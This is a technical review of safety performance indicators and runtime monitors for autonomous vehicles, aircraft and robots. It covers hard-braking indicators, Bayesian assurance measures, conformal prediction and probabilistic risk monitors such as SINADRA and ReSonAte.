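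Road segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, and hard braking appeared on 18 times as many segments as crashes did. One freeway merge in California had about 70 times the state's average freeway rate of hard braking and a crash roughly every six weeks. But the relationship was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient for hard braking was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If these coefficients apply to the natural logarithm of the braking rate, a segment with twice as much hard braking would have about 17% more crashes in Virginia and only 1.4% more in California. Both results are statistically significant, but hard braking cannot be converted into an expected number of crashes when the coefficients differ about tenfold between states.

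Calling the braking a "leading" indicator is also problematic because it took place after the crashes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this timing limits their result to factors that stay stable for years, such as the layout of a road. Arora and Li add that the results do not support conclusions about driving behaviour independent of location. An SPI for a driverless fleet usually has to support such conclusions, since the developer wants to know whether the cars have started to drive worse on the same roads.

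*Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk* (2026) used data from a single half-year to match 8.5 million connected-vehicle records with about 45,000 crashes on one-mile segments of New Jersey interstates. Each additional braking event was associated with about 1% more expected crashes. The braking threshold was about 1.8 m/s², much gentler than Google's, so the two studies count different events. The result is also based on event counts, and busy segments tend to have more braking and more crashes. *The Harsh Truth* (2026) analysed 3.4 million harsh driving events in Milan and found in its regressions that segment length and traffic were the strongest positive predictors of harsh braking. An indicator that ignores exposure may therefore mostly measure traffic.

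Near misses have a longer record as substitutes for crashes. McClafferty and Walker (2024), in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*, define a near-crash as an event in which someone had to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre to avoid a crash, often with two seconds or less to respond. They cite a 2010 study that found that crashes and near-crashes have similar causes and that their frequencies are strongly related. They add that near-crashes are difficult to grade because there is no damage to measure and drivers often swerve or brake harder than they need to.

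*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) used 2,000 near-crashes from a large American study that recorded everyday driving. Raters graded each one's severity, and the researchers compared the grades with real crashes and normal driving. They concluded that near-crashes can stand in for crashes of moderate and high severity, but that extreme crashes need more work. This is a reason for caution in safety cases, where the most severe crashes matter most. Even if near-crashes closely resemble crashes, a developer cannot infer from that how many near-crashes to expect for each crash.

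For rule violations, the most relevant evidence comes from insurance. Guillen, Pérez-Marín and Nielsen (2024), in *Pricing weekly motor insurance drivers' with behavioral and contextual telematics data*, followed 19,214 drivers over 55 weeks and 181 million km. They recorded how often each driver exceeded the speed limit, on what kinds of road and how far they drove at night, and matched this with reported accidents. Data from one week improved predictions of accidents in the next. This study's design is the closest of these to what an SPI needs, because it follows drivers instead of places and the warning comes before the accident. GHSA's *distracted driving raises crash risk 240 percent* associates excessive speeding with a 71% increase in predicted losses and frequent hard braking with a 103% increase, but predicted losses are weaker evidence than observed crashes.

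All of this evidence comes from human drivers and may not apply to autonomous vehicles. If a software update makes a car brake early for doubtful objects, hard braking may increase while the risk to pedestrians falls. An update that makes the car overlook pedestrians will stop it from braking for them, so the indicator will improve as the car becomes more dangerous. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) concludes that near-miss measures are reliable for ranking situations by severity but unreliable for estimating absolute risk, partly because their correlation with crashes changes with context and threshold.

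Developers can reasonably use hard braking to decide which roads or recordings to examine first. To use it as evidence that a fleet is safe, they would have to state its link to harm as a separate claim and test that claim on their own vehicles. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, UL 4600 also highly recommends comparing predictions from leading metrics with later results from lagging metrics, and recalibrating the leading ones.

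### The safety measurement basis

A developer with hundreds of indicators needs a way to keep track of where each number comes from and what it tests. Denney and Pai, who work at NASA's Ames Research Center, propose a structure for this that they call a *safety measurement basis*. It has three levels:

- *Measures* are quantities that someone can observe directly in the system, its surroundings or its development process, such as the time or the state of a switch.
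- *Metrics* are calculated from measures, from other metrics and from values in the safety case. They can cover the latest mission or all missions so far.
- *Indicators* combine a metric with a threshold and an exposure.

Each indicator also links to the part of the safety case that it tests. This can be a claim, an assumption, a requirement, a piece of evidence, or an event or barrier in the bow-tie diagram. Denney and Pai stress the links to the diagram because a safety argument can show which claim has failed but not how much more dangerous the system has become. The diagram has a probability for each event and barrier, so engineers can calculate how a weaker barrier changes the chance of an accident.

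The paper also gives a two-part test of whether the indicators match the argument. First, if an engineer builds a bare argument from the indicators alone and then extracts the indicators from it, the result should be exactly the original set. Second, if the engineer extracts the indicators from the full argument and builds a bare argument from them, the full argument may contain more reasoning than the bare one but must not conflict with it. If both conditions hold, every indicator has a place in the argument, and everything in the argument that can be given a number has an indicator.

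According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, it is feasible to attach SPIs to only some of the claims in a large safety case. Denney and Pai's software, AdvoCATE, can import live data, calculate the indicators and show in green or red whether each threshold condition holds. They describe this version as preliminary, and their numerical examples are illustrative, so they have not yet shown how well the framework works for a fleet in service.

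### From raw data to a claim

One of the barriers for the taxiing aircraft is *perception failover*, which switches off the learned perception when it can no longer be trusted. The example here is a low-visibility taxi operation at dusk on a wet runway, with no crosswind. The aircraft moves at 25 knots, and the camera may lose sight of the centreline markings. An indicator for this barrier, adapted from Denney and Pai, could have these parts:

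| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Measures | Camera images, time of day, visibility, wind, runway wetness, software version, and whether the learned perception is in use |
| Metric 1: demands | Number of times the markings disappeared from view in these conditions |
| Metric 2: failures | Number of those times when the learned perception stayed in use for more than one second |
| Indicator | At most 2 failures in 10 demands |
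| Barrier | Perception failover |
| Claim | In these conditions, the barrier works at least as reliably as the safety case assumes |

The one-second limit is invented, because Denney and Pai do not define what counts as a failure. An engineer has to define it before collecting data, or people reviewing the same recording will count failures differently. The count of demands also has to come from a source other than the network, such as people looking through the images or a separate detector for the markings.

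Counting demands separately departs from Denney and Pai's method. They count taxi operations in the stated conditions and subtract the failures to get the number of successes, so an operation in which the markings stayed visible counts as a success even though the aircraft never needed the barrier. Suppose the fleet completes 40 taxi operations in these conditions, the markings disappear once in each of 10 of them, and the failover fails 3 times. The failure rate per operation is 7.5%, well below a limit of 2 in 10, but the rate per demand is 30%, which violates the indicator even if emergency braking kept the aircraft on the runway every time.

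Denney and Pai add that the definition of a failure should stay fixed as operating practice changes over the years. Suppose an airport wants aircraft to clear the runway faster, and the operator lets the learned perception stay in use for three seconds instead of one. The definition should remain at one second, so that the count rises and shows that the operator has weakened the barrier. If someone changes the definition to match the new practice, the count will stay low while the safety margin shrinks, and this practical drift will go unnoticed.

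The measures include the software version because UL 4600 requires developers to link SPI data to the configuration that produced it. Otherwise, hundreds of good results from an old version could hide a series of failures in a new one.

### What developers publish

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) is Waymo's most detailed public account of its method. Waymo judges whether its service is safe enough using *acceptance criteria* based on SPIs. SPIs can measure any point on the causal chain from a triggering condition, through hazardous behaviour, to harm. Waymo regards indicators near the end of the chain, such as collision counts, as lagging and those near the beginning as leading.

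The method divides hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards are built into the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards arise from how the car drives, for instance too close to other road users. In-service operational hazards come from the surrounding service, as when an intruder gets into a car. For behavioural hazards, Waymo checks that its criteria cover five dimensions:

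- how severe the harm could be
- whether the Waymo car started the conflict or responded to someone else
- whether the criterion concerns obeying the rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
- whether the system is working normally or in a degraded state
- whether the criterion applies to single events or only to totals

A developer could use this list to find gaps in its own indicators. For example, if every SPI measured only conflicts that other drivers started, none would show that the developer's cars had begun to cause conflicts.

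Favarò and colleagues call their work "a methods paper, not a results paper", and it contains no indicator values or thresholds. An outsider can judge whether the scheme is sensible, but has to trust Waymo that the company applies it and that the cars meet the criteria. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2026) describes one method in more detail. Waymo tests its software in scenarios where another road user creates a conflict that requires an urgent evasive manoeuvre. These tests provide evidence of how the software behaves in those scenarios, but Waymo would still need an SPI to check whether the fleet behaves the same way on the road.

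The results Waymo does publish are mostly lagging indicators. Its safety website compares its crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo calls this data "retrospective validation" and says it judges readiness through its safety case. Scanlon and colleagues have refined the human benchmark by calculating separate crash rates for different hours and days, since people crash more often at night, especially at weekends. Without this adjustment, a robotaxi fleet that works mainly on weekend nights would look less safe than it is.

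Outsiders can check some of these figures because Waymo also publishes its mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used that mileage in the study presented in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. According to IIHS, Waymo reported 20.9 million miles in Phoenix in 2024, 13.5 million in San Francisco and 5.03 million in Los Angeles, while other operators release little or no mileage. American companies have to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders cannot calculate even a simple collision rate for most fleets.

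## Building a monitor of confidence in an assurance property

Asaadi and colleagues built a confidence monitor for the taxiing aircraft. Its output, which they call an *assurance measure*, is the probability that the true offset is below 2 m, given the images and estimates so far. Their industrial partners got the 2 m limit from professional pilots.

Suppose the neural network estimates an offset of 0.5 m from a hazy image. An ordinary monitor would assume the estimate is correct, compare it with the 2 m limit and report no violation. The assurance measure for the same image could be only 80% if estimates from similar images were often wrong in the data used to build the monitor. The measure covers only one property of one aircraft, so using field data to update confidence in a whole safety argument is a separate task.

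### A Bayesian network for the taxiing aircraft

Asaadi and colleagues calculate the probability with a *dynamic Bayesian network*, which repeats the same variables at every time step and links each step to the next. It has five variables:

| Variable | Known during taxiing? | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| True offset | No | Nine intervals: seven within 2 m of the centreline and one beyond the limit on each side |
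| Estimated offset | Yes | Six intervals |
| Estimated heading error | Yes | Three intervals, divided at 3 degrees left and right |
| Camera image | Yes | Pixel values |
| Outlier detector | Yes | Image is unusual, or not |

The true offset depends on its value one step earlier, because an aircraft cannot move sideways instantly, and on the earlier estimates, because the controller used them to steer. If the perception network wrongly places the aircraft 1 m left of the line, the controller will steer right, so the monitor should predict that the true offset will move right. The present image and the outlier detector provide evidence about where the aircraft is now.

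The team set the probabilities from about 37,000 simulated images for which the simulator recorded the true offset. They started with equal probabilities for the links between steps and adjusted them to fit the simulated runs. They trained 280 decision trees for the link from image to offset, and the trees' combined output gives a probability for each of the nine intervals. A more complex statistical model from their earlier work needed too much computation for images.

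At each time step, the monitor does the following:

1. It takes the previous probabilities for the true offset and updates them for the aircraft's likely movement.
2. It combines them with the evidence from the new image.
3. It adds up the probabilities of the seven intervals within 2 m. The sum is the assurance measure.
4. It repeats the movement update six times, for 0.33 seconds each, without any new image. This gives the two-second forecast.

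The forecast should become more uncertain the further ahead it looks, because no new evidence arrives to correct it. In one published example, the assurance measure for the present moment was about 95%.

Because the monitor keeps a probability for every interval, it can also be used with a different limit. The industrial partners asked for a second limit of 1.43 m, and supporting it only changes which intervals are summed. A monitor trained to output a single probability for the 2 m limit would need retraining. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) addresses this problem for monitors that have only camera images, by predicting reusable intermediate quantities from which the monitor can check a range of requirements.

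### How an unusual image lowers confidence

When the outlier detector flags an image, the image no longer counts as a good sign of where the aircraft is, and the probability spreads out over more intervals. In the extreme case, when the observations are unlike anything in the data behind the monitor, it gives every interval the same probability. The figures for the familiar image below are invented:

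| True offset, either side | Familiar image | No usable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.28 m | 50% | 11% |
| 0.28 to 0.85 m | 34% | 22% |
| 0.85 to 1.43 m | 10% | 22% |
| 1.43 to 2 m | 4% | 22% |
| Beyond 2 m | 2% | 22% |
| **Assurance measure** | **98%** | **78%** |

The 78% comes only from the way the designers divided the runway, since seven of the nine intervals lie within the limit. If the probability were spread evenly across a 30 m runway, only 13% would lie within 2 m. The team's threshold for action was a 30% probability of being beyond the limit, but equal probabilities for the nine intervals put only 22% there, so an aircraft with no usable evidence about its position could carry on taxiing. Anyone who copies this design should check what the monitor outputs when its inputs are worthless, and perhaps let the outlier detector trigger a response directly. Even that would not help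 with images that the perception network misreads but the detector fails to flag.

### Results in simulation

To test the monitor, Asaadi and colleagues converted its output to a yes or no and compared it with the aircraft's true position. They did the same for the perception system alone, counting an estimated offset of 2 m or more as a reported violation. The table below restates five of their tests as violations caught and false alarms. The share of violations caught is the paper's "specificity", because the paper uses "positive" to mean that the property holds.

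| Test conditions | Perception alone: caught | Perception alone: false alarms | Monitor: caught | Monitor: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 07:30 | 95% | 15% | 100% | 0% |
| Clear, 10:15 | 87% | 17% | 100% | 0% |
| Overcast, 07:30 | 85% | 13% | 100% | 0% |
| Overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 0% | 99% | 20% |
| Clear, 11:45 | 20% | 0% | 80% | 2% |

The perception network in the first three tests had trained on clear and overcast afternoons, while the one in the last two had trained only on clear mornings and afternoons. Under an overcast sky at 12:15, this second network almost never reported a violation (specificity 0.01). The monitor raised specificity to 0.99 but gave false alarms in a fifth of the acceptable positions. At 11:45 in clear weather, the network's specificity was only 0.2 even though it had trained on other clear mornings, so familiar weather does not guarantee good estimates.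 The monitor raised specificity to 0.8, which means it still missed one violation in five.

The three perfect results are weaker evidence than they appear because the paper does not report how many violations each test contained. If there were only 20, a monitor that misses one violation in eight on average would still catch all of them about 7% of the time. Successive images from one taxi run are also very similar, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent images.

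The team ran all the tests in one flight simulator, with the aircraft taxiing at constant speed, and varied the cloud cover and the time of day between 07:30 and 14:00. The images used to build the monitor came from the same simulator as the test images but did not cover the particular test conditions. Taxiing on a real runway involves dirty lenses, worn paint and weather that the simulator did not produce. The team describe the validation as not exhaustive and say only that they are "cautiously optimistic".

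The results also provide little information about the monitor's probabilities, because the test used only its yes-or-no answers. They do not show whether the monitor is *calibrated*, meaning that the aircraft is within 2 m in 95% of the moments when the monitor outputs 95%, and likewise for other probabilities.

### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

For the underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, Ruchkin and colleagues propose to estimate the probability that the assumptions behind its safety proof hold now. This is a lower bound on the probability of safety, since a broken assumption does not always lead to an accident. The bound is more useful if the monitor leaves out assumptions that don't matter at the moment. Three assumptions always matter:

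- The vehicle is in a state from which the proof succeeded.
- It responds to commands as the model predicts.
- Its readings of the distance and heading to the pipeline are accurate enough.

If the vehicle has detected an obstacle, the obstacle must also be real and the distance reading accurate enough. If it has not, the only extra assumption is that it has not overlooked one. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the assumptions about false and overlooked obstacles, but the explanation beside it gives them in this order.)

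*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) turns this proposal into a three-step method. Engineers first prove safety under explicit assumptions. They then build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it on recorded runs. Finally, they combine the monitors' outputs, for example by multiplying them.

In the underwater vehicle test, the proof depended on two assumptions. For the assumption about the vehicle's state, the monitor keeps a large set of guesses about the vehicle's position and heading, and gives more weight to guesses that fit the sonar readings. Its confidence is the share of the weight on guesses from which the proof succeeded. The monitor for the other assumption checks whether the four latest observations fit the model of the vehicle's movement. In a third of the runs, on average, a fin got stuck and limited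 how sharply the vehicle could turn.

The team measured how well each monitor separated safe from unsafe moments. Their score is the probability that a random safe moment receives higher confidence than a random unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. They also tested a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill:

| | Underwater vehicle | Car on a hill |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor of the state | 0.80 | 0.70 |
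| Monitor of the movement model | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Product of the two | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Combination learned from joint data | 0.92 | 0.76 |

In simulation, multiplying the monitors' outputs helped the car more than the underwater vehicle, for which the product was barely better than the state monitor alone. On average, the product differed from the actual frequency of safe outcomes by 11 percentage points for the underwater vehicle and 13 for the car. The learned combination was much better for the underwater vehicle, but it requires recordings in which both monitors ran together. With the product, separate teams can develop and calibrate their monitors independently.

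### When multiplying confidences is valid

Multiplying the probabilities treats the assumptions as independent. If two assumptions each hold 90% of the time, the product is 81%. If they always fail together, for example in murky water, both hold 90% of the time, so the product is too low and may cause needless stops. If they never fail together, both hold 80% of the time, so the product is slightly too high.

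A shared cause of failure is more dangerous when safety needs only one of two assumptions to hold, as with two redundant sensors. If each sensor works 90% of the time and they fail independently, at least one works 99% of the time. If murky water disables both together, at least one works only 90% of the time, and the chance of losing both is 10%, ten times the estimate of a monitor that assumes independence.

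Ruchkin and colleagues prove limits on the product's error for two monitors. The proofs require that:

- each monitor's probabilities are within a known distance of the true frequencies
- once the combined confidence is known, whether one assumption holds gives no further information about the other
- the combined confidence adds nothing to what each monitor already shows about its own assumption

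Suppose each monitor is off by at most 5 percentage points. If the product is 95%, each monitor's output must be at least 95%, because the product of two probabilities can't exceed either one. Each assumption then has at least a 90% probability of holding, and the probability that both hold is at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. By the same reasoning, a product of 50% guarantees only 0.45 × 0.45, or 20%. A designer can therefore rely on high values much more than on middling ones.

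The average error has a separate limit, which also depends on how much the monitors' outputs vary. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the largest errors of the two monitors and *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the variances of their outputs, the limit is √(*V*₁*V*₂) + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₁*e*₂ in ordinary cases. With largest errors of 5 points and standard deviations of 0.2, this is about 14 points. The limit also requires that knowing the combined confidence does not make either monitor's output more variable. The researchers found no violation of this condition in their experiments but could not prove that it holds in general.

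These limits concern the assumptions. The product is also close to the probability of safety only if the system is usually unsafe when the assumptions fail. This held in both tests. When the assumptions failed, the underwater vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time and the car 18%.

Engineers can also calibrate the monitors to avoid overconfidence. For the underwater vehicle's monitor, this removed an overstatement of up to 18 points, but it raised the average error from 11 points to 31 because its estimates became far too pessimistic. For the car, the overstatement hardly changed.

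### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses a system's past errors to put a limit on its next one, with a chosen error rate. It works with any neural network and does not assume that the errors follow a particular distribution. For the taxiing aircraft and an error rate of 5%, it could work like this:

1. Collect 99 images that played no part in training, with the true offset for each.
2. Calculate how far the network's estimate was from the truth in each image.
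3. Sort the errors and take the 95th smallest. In general, with *n* images and an error rate α, this is number (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Add this error to each new estimate and subtract it to get a range.

If the 95th smallest error is 0.6 m, an estimate of 1.2 m gives a range from 0.6 to 1.8 m, which lies within the limit. An estimate of 1.6 m gives a range from 1.0 to 2.2 m, so the monitor cannot confirm that the property holds.

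The guarantee depends on the new image being drawn in the same way as the other 99. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 95% probability of being among the 95 smallest. The technical condition is *exchangeability*, which means that the joint probability of the old and new images doesn't depend on their order. Fog that arrives after calibration breaks this condition.

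Even when the condition holds, 95% is an average over all images. If 8% of images contain glare, the range could be right for only half of those images and 99% of the rest, and the average would still be 95%.

Conformal prediction's guarantee depends on calibration data that represent operation, and a monitor can break this condition by changing how the vehicle drives. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) tested the method in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, using a simulated wheeled robot in place of a taxiing aircraft. They divided the robot's offset and heading into 15 possible states. For each image, the monitor produces a set of states that should include the true one, and it allows a steering command only if that command is acceptable for every state in the set. But the calibration images came from random positions on the taxiway, whereas the robot reaches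 some positions more often than others when the monitor is running. The team therefore do not claim a guarantee for the complete system. They suggest collecting new images with the monitor running, recalibrating and repeating, but leave this to future work.

Their results also show the drawback of a stricter guarantee. With the target at 95%, the robot failed less often and completed more of its runs than it did without conformal prediction. At 99% and above, the sets became so large that often no command was acceptable for every state in them, and the robot failed less often mainly because it got stuck.

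*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) applies conformal prediction to predictive monitoring, which checks a system's possible future paths against a formal requirement. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) addresses conditions that differ from those during calibration. No such method can cover every change, so the engineer still has to justify how large a change to allow for.

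Conformal prediction can also supply an outlier detector. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, measures how strange each new image is and calculates the share of calibration images that are at least as strange. One small share may be chance, but a run of them suggests that the surroundings have changed. Successive camera frames are not independent, so the method for image sequences uses only a short window and treats the frames within it as exchangeable. In a separate test on individual airport images from Boeing, the detector was trained on aircraft and ground vehicles, then tested on whether it flagged people as unfamiliar. It scored about 0.85 on the same scale as above, which is useful but leaves many errors.

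### Controlling false alarms over a whole run

A false-alarm rate of 5% per image can cause false alarms in far more than 5% of runs. If a monitor made 100 independent checks per run, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, 99.4% of harmless runs would have at least one. Successive images are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but the per-image rate would still understate the share of runs with a false alarm.

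*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a simple way to set an alarm threshold for robots with learned controllers. Engineers record the highest warning score in each of a set of successful runs and apply conformal prediction to those scores. The resulting threshold limits the share of successful runs with any false alarm, provided that new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) uses a threshold that changes during the run, which helps when normal scores are higher at some stages of a task than at others. Both methods guarantee only a limit on false alarms. A monitor that never raised an alarm would meet that limit, so engineers need recordings of failures to find out how many the monitor misses.

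A small number of calibration runs also weakens the guarantee. With 20 runs and a 5% error rate, the formula selects the highest of the 20 scores. Taking the 95th percentile instead selects the second-highest score, which guarantees only 19/21, or about 90%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses an uncorrected threshold like this, so it describes its error rate as approximate.

A detector can raise far more false alarms on real robots than its threshold was meant to allow. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) set thresholds for several detectors so that about 90% of successful runs should pass without an alarm. With one of these detectors, only 39.8% of successful runs did so in the real-world tests.

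*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) monitors a *barrier certificate*, a mathematical function that supports a claim that the system will stay away from unsafe states. A certificate learned in simulation can become invalid when the environment changes. The monitor accumulates evidence against the certificate during a run, and its limit on false alarms holds whenever the monitor stops. This suits a live monitor, which may have to act at any moment.

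### Recent results for cameras

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, predict the probability of safety directly from recent camera images, without a model of the vehicle's movement. They tested a simulated racing car, a simulated pole balanced on a cart, and a small physical car that had to stay in its lane. They grouped the predictions and used conformal prediction to calculate, for each group, an upper bound on the gap between the average predicted probability and the share of safe outcomes. The bounds were meant to hold in 95% of cases, and they held in 96.2% for the racing car, 96.1% for the pole and 98.5% for the physical car. For the physical car, the average bound was about 6 percentage points, so a prediction of 90% stands for a range from roughly 84% to 96%.

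These figures are averages over groups, and individual predictions were much less reliable. When Mao and colleagues had each predictor label the physical car "safe" or "unsafe" 30 frames ahead, 25 to 41% of the cases that turned out unsafe were labeled safe, depending on the predictor. At 90 frames, the range was 37 to 48%. They conclude that a probability is a more suitable output than a yes or no for systems this uncertain.

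Unfamiliar images reduced accuracy further. Some of the predictors generate a future image and then classify it as safe or unsafe. For the racing car, the classifier labelled 0.4% of unsafe situations as safe in ordinary images, but 53% in distorted ones. The team reduced the 53% to 7% by adjusting the classifier during operation until its output was consistent across altered copies of the same image. For the physical car, the same adjustment reduced the error rate only from 18% to 9%.

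A monitor can also check the perception network against known facts about the surroundings. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that locates the four corners of a runway during a landing approach and estimates the uncertainty of each location. The version used for monitoring had a mean error of 0.8 pixels on 1,261 images. It was slightly overconfident, and the team suggest increasing its uncertainty estimates by about 20% for safety-critical use.

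The monitor calculates which aircraft position best fits the four runway corners, then calculates where the corners should appear from that position. If no position fits, at least one corner must be wrong, however small its stated uncertainty. Engineers developed this kind of check to detect faulty satellite signals in GPS navigation. Valentin and colleagues tested it by misplacing the far end of the runway by 184 m, an error they had seen the network make, and the check clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones. The check becomes weaker when the errors in the corners are related. If all four corners shift together in a way that matches another possible aircraft position, they fit that position perfectly and the monitor misses the error.

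## Building a probabilistic risk monitor

Engineers who set a vehicle's safety rules at design time have to allow for the worst situation it could meet, and the vehicle follows those rules even in milder situations. Reich and Trapp (2020) argue in *SINADRA* that such worst-case assumptions prevent autonomous vehicles from using their full performance. Rasmus Adler, Reich's colleague at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, names lower speed as one result.

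Suppose a car follows another at 54 km/h. The front car can brake at 8 m/s², and the rear car would start braking half a second later at 6 m/s². To avoid a collision, the rear car needs a gap of 12.2 m if the front car brakes at 8 m/s², but only 0.75 m if it brakes at 3 m/s². A worst-case rule requires 12.2 m all the time, even when the front car has no reason to brake hard. A risk monitor estimates how likely hard braking currently is, so the rear car could keep a larger gap near a busy crosswalk than on an open road.

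### SINADRA: predicting what others will do

SINADRA stands for Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment. Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*, turned the framework into open-source software and demonstrated it in CARLA, a driving simulator, by estimating the risk that a vehicle in front will brake. The software works in four stages. With invented numbers and a gap of 10 m, they could go like this:

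1. The software recognises the type of situation, such as following a car towards a crosswalk.
2. A Bayesian network predicts what the front driver will do from things that could cause a change. With no pedestrian in view, the probability of hard braking in the next two seconds might be 1 in 100,000. With a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, it might be 1 in 10.
3. The software generates the paths that the front car could take and how likely each one is.
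4. It compares those paths with the car's own plan and calculates the risk. Hard braking would lead to a collision at about 18 km/h, and gentle braking would not lead to one.

The front car is moving at a steady 54 km/h with or without the pedestrian. A monitor that uses only positions and speeds would therefore estimate the same risk in both cases until the front car slowed down. Reich and colleagues include causes such as the pedestrian so that the estimate can rise earlier.

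*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes the final output as a risk classification for behaviours the vehicle is considering, such as keeping its speed. An earlier monitor from the same institute rated collisions by severity and by how controllable the situation was. SINADRA added road layout, lighting, weather, traffic rules and the way road users react to each other, which the earlier monitor ignored because it was meant to work anywhere.

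Other designs handle the later stages differently. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles from Spatio-Temporal Probabilistic Occupancy Heatmaps* (2025) predicts where on the road other vehicles may be at each future moment, then estimates the collision risk along the planned path. For robots that navigate by camera, *CRA* (2026) replaces a fixed minimum distance with a continuous risk score that varies with the object, its relative motion and the robot's route.

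SINADRA's estimate depends on which causes its Bayesian network includes and whether the car's sensors can detect them. If the vehicle in front is a van that hides the pedestrian, the network may still output 1 in 100,000. Schneider and colleagues suggest assuming a higher risk when perception is uncertain, but this helps only if the car can detect that its view is blocked.

### ReSonAte: calculating a rate of harm

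Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, start from a bow-tie diagram and give every threat a rate and every barrier a probability of success. These numbers can change during operation with three kinds of information: faults in the system, conditions such as the weather, and the outputs of other monitors. Their main example is a simulated car that drives through a town using cameras and a neural network:

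| Part of the diagram | For the car | What its number depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | A pedestrian crosses, or another vehicle is in the way | Rates measured in the simulator |
| Barrier before the hazard | The neural network slows the car in time | Blur or blockage of three cameras, and how unusual the images are |
| Hazard | The car approaches the obstruction too fast | Calculated |
| Barrier after the hazard | Radar-based emergency braking | Rain and radar failure |
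| Consequence | Collision | Calculated |

A threat leads to a collision only if every barrier in its way fails. If the threat occurs *r* times a minute and the barriers fail with probabilities *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, the expected number of collisions per minute is:

λ = *r* × *f*₁ × *f*₂ × …

If several threats can lead to the same hazard, the monitor adds up their contributions. It then converts the rate into the probability of at least one collision in a time *t*:

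1 − exp(−λ*t*)

Suppose there are two threats a minute, and the barriers fail with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. The collision rate is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04 a minute, and the chance of a collision within a minute is 3.9%. If a blocked camera raises the first barrier's failure probability to 0.7, the rate becomes 0.28 a minute and the chance rises to 24%. The monitor can calculate this increase before any collision or near miss happens, because the only new information it needs is that the camera is blocked.

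Converting λ to a probability assumes that it stays constant during *t*. Hartsell and colleagues set *t* to one minute, but even that can be too long if the car is about to drive into heavy rain.

ReSonAte can also track whether a repair has reduced the risk. In a simulated underwater vehicle, one thruster's efficiency fell to 60%, and the estimated chance of a collision rose to 25%. The vehicle then redistributed the work among its thrusters, and the estimate fell to 15%. Hartsell and colleagues had not yet checked these figures against many runs.

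### Where the barrier probabilities come from

To measure how well the neural network reacts to other vehicles, the team simulated 300 drives in which other vehicles were the only threat. Weather and camera faults varied between drives. If the network fails *k* times in *n* drives with a given fault, the estimated failure probability is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is the failure rate after adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success. For example, two failures in 18 drives give 3/20, or 15%.

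The barrier depends on six yes-or-no signals, which report blur and blockage for each of the three cameras, and on a continuous score for unusual images. The six signals alone have 64 combinations, so 300 drives would provide fewer than five per combination on average. The team therefore estimated the effect of each signal separately and combined the results. With *k* signals, the formula is:

P(works | all signals) = P(works | signal 1) × … × P(works | signal *k*) / P(works)^(*k* − 1)

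The printed formula numbers the signals from 0 to *m* but raises P(works) to the power *m* − 1 instead of *m*. If the barrier works 90% of the time overall, 80% with a blurred left camera and 70% with a blocked centre camera, the corrected formula gives a 62% chance that it works when both faults are present (0.8 × 0.7/0.9).

This shortcut assumes that the signals are independent, both overall and among the drives in which the barrier worked. It could fail badly if each of two cameras has a fault that is harmless alone because the other camera makes up for it. It can also produce probabilities above 100%. If the barrier works 80% of the time overall and 95% of the time under each of two good conditions, the formula gives 113% when both conditions hold. Anyone who uses it should check for such results, which prove that the assumptions are wrong for those data, and should simulate the most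 important combinations directly.

### Results in simulation

Hartsell and colleagues compared the estimated collision rate with the actual number of collisions in 608 simulated drives. Drives with higher estimates had more collisions on average. The estimates were close to the actual rates up to about one collision a minute but tended to be too high above that.

The team also compared ReSonAte with a constant rate of 0.829 collisions a minute, the average over all the drives. They used the log-likelihood, which measures how well predictions fit what happened and is higher when the fit is better. It was −709.8 for ReSonAte and −740.7 for the constant rate. This is a clear advantage for ReSonAte, especially since the constant rate was calculated from the same collisions it was tested on. However, the difference is only about 0.05 per drive, so ReSonAte's estimate is much more useful for comparing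 groups of drives than for predicting the outcome of one.

A car that crashes almost once a minute is also far from one that a regulator would approve. Because the crashes were so frequent, a few hundred drives were enough to estimate the barrier probabilities. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that accidents in a finished product would come from rare combinations of faults and conditions, which random sampling seldom produces. The calibration and test data came from the same simulator, and their scenes may have overlapped.

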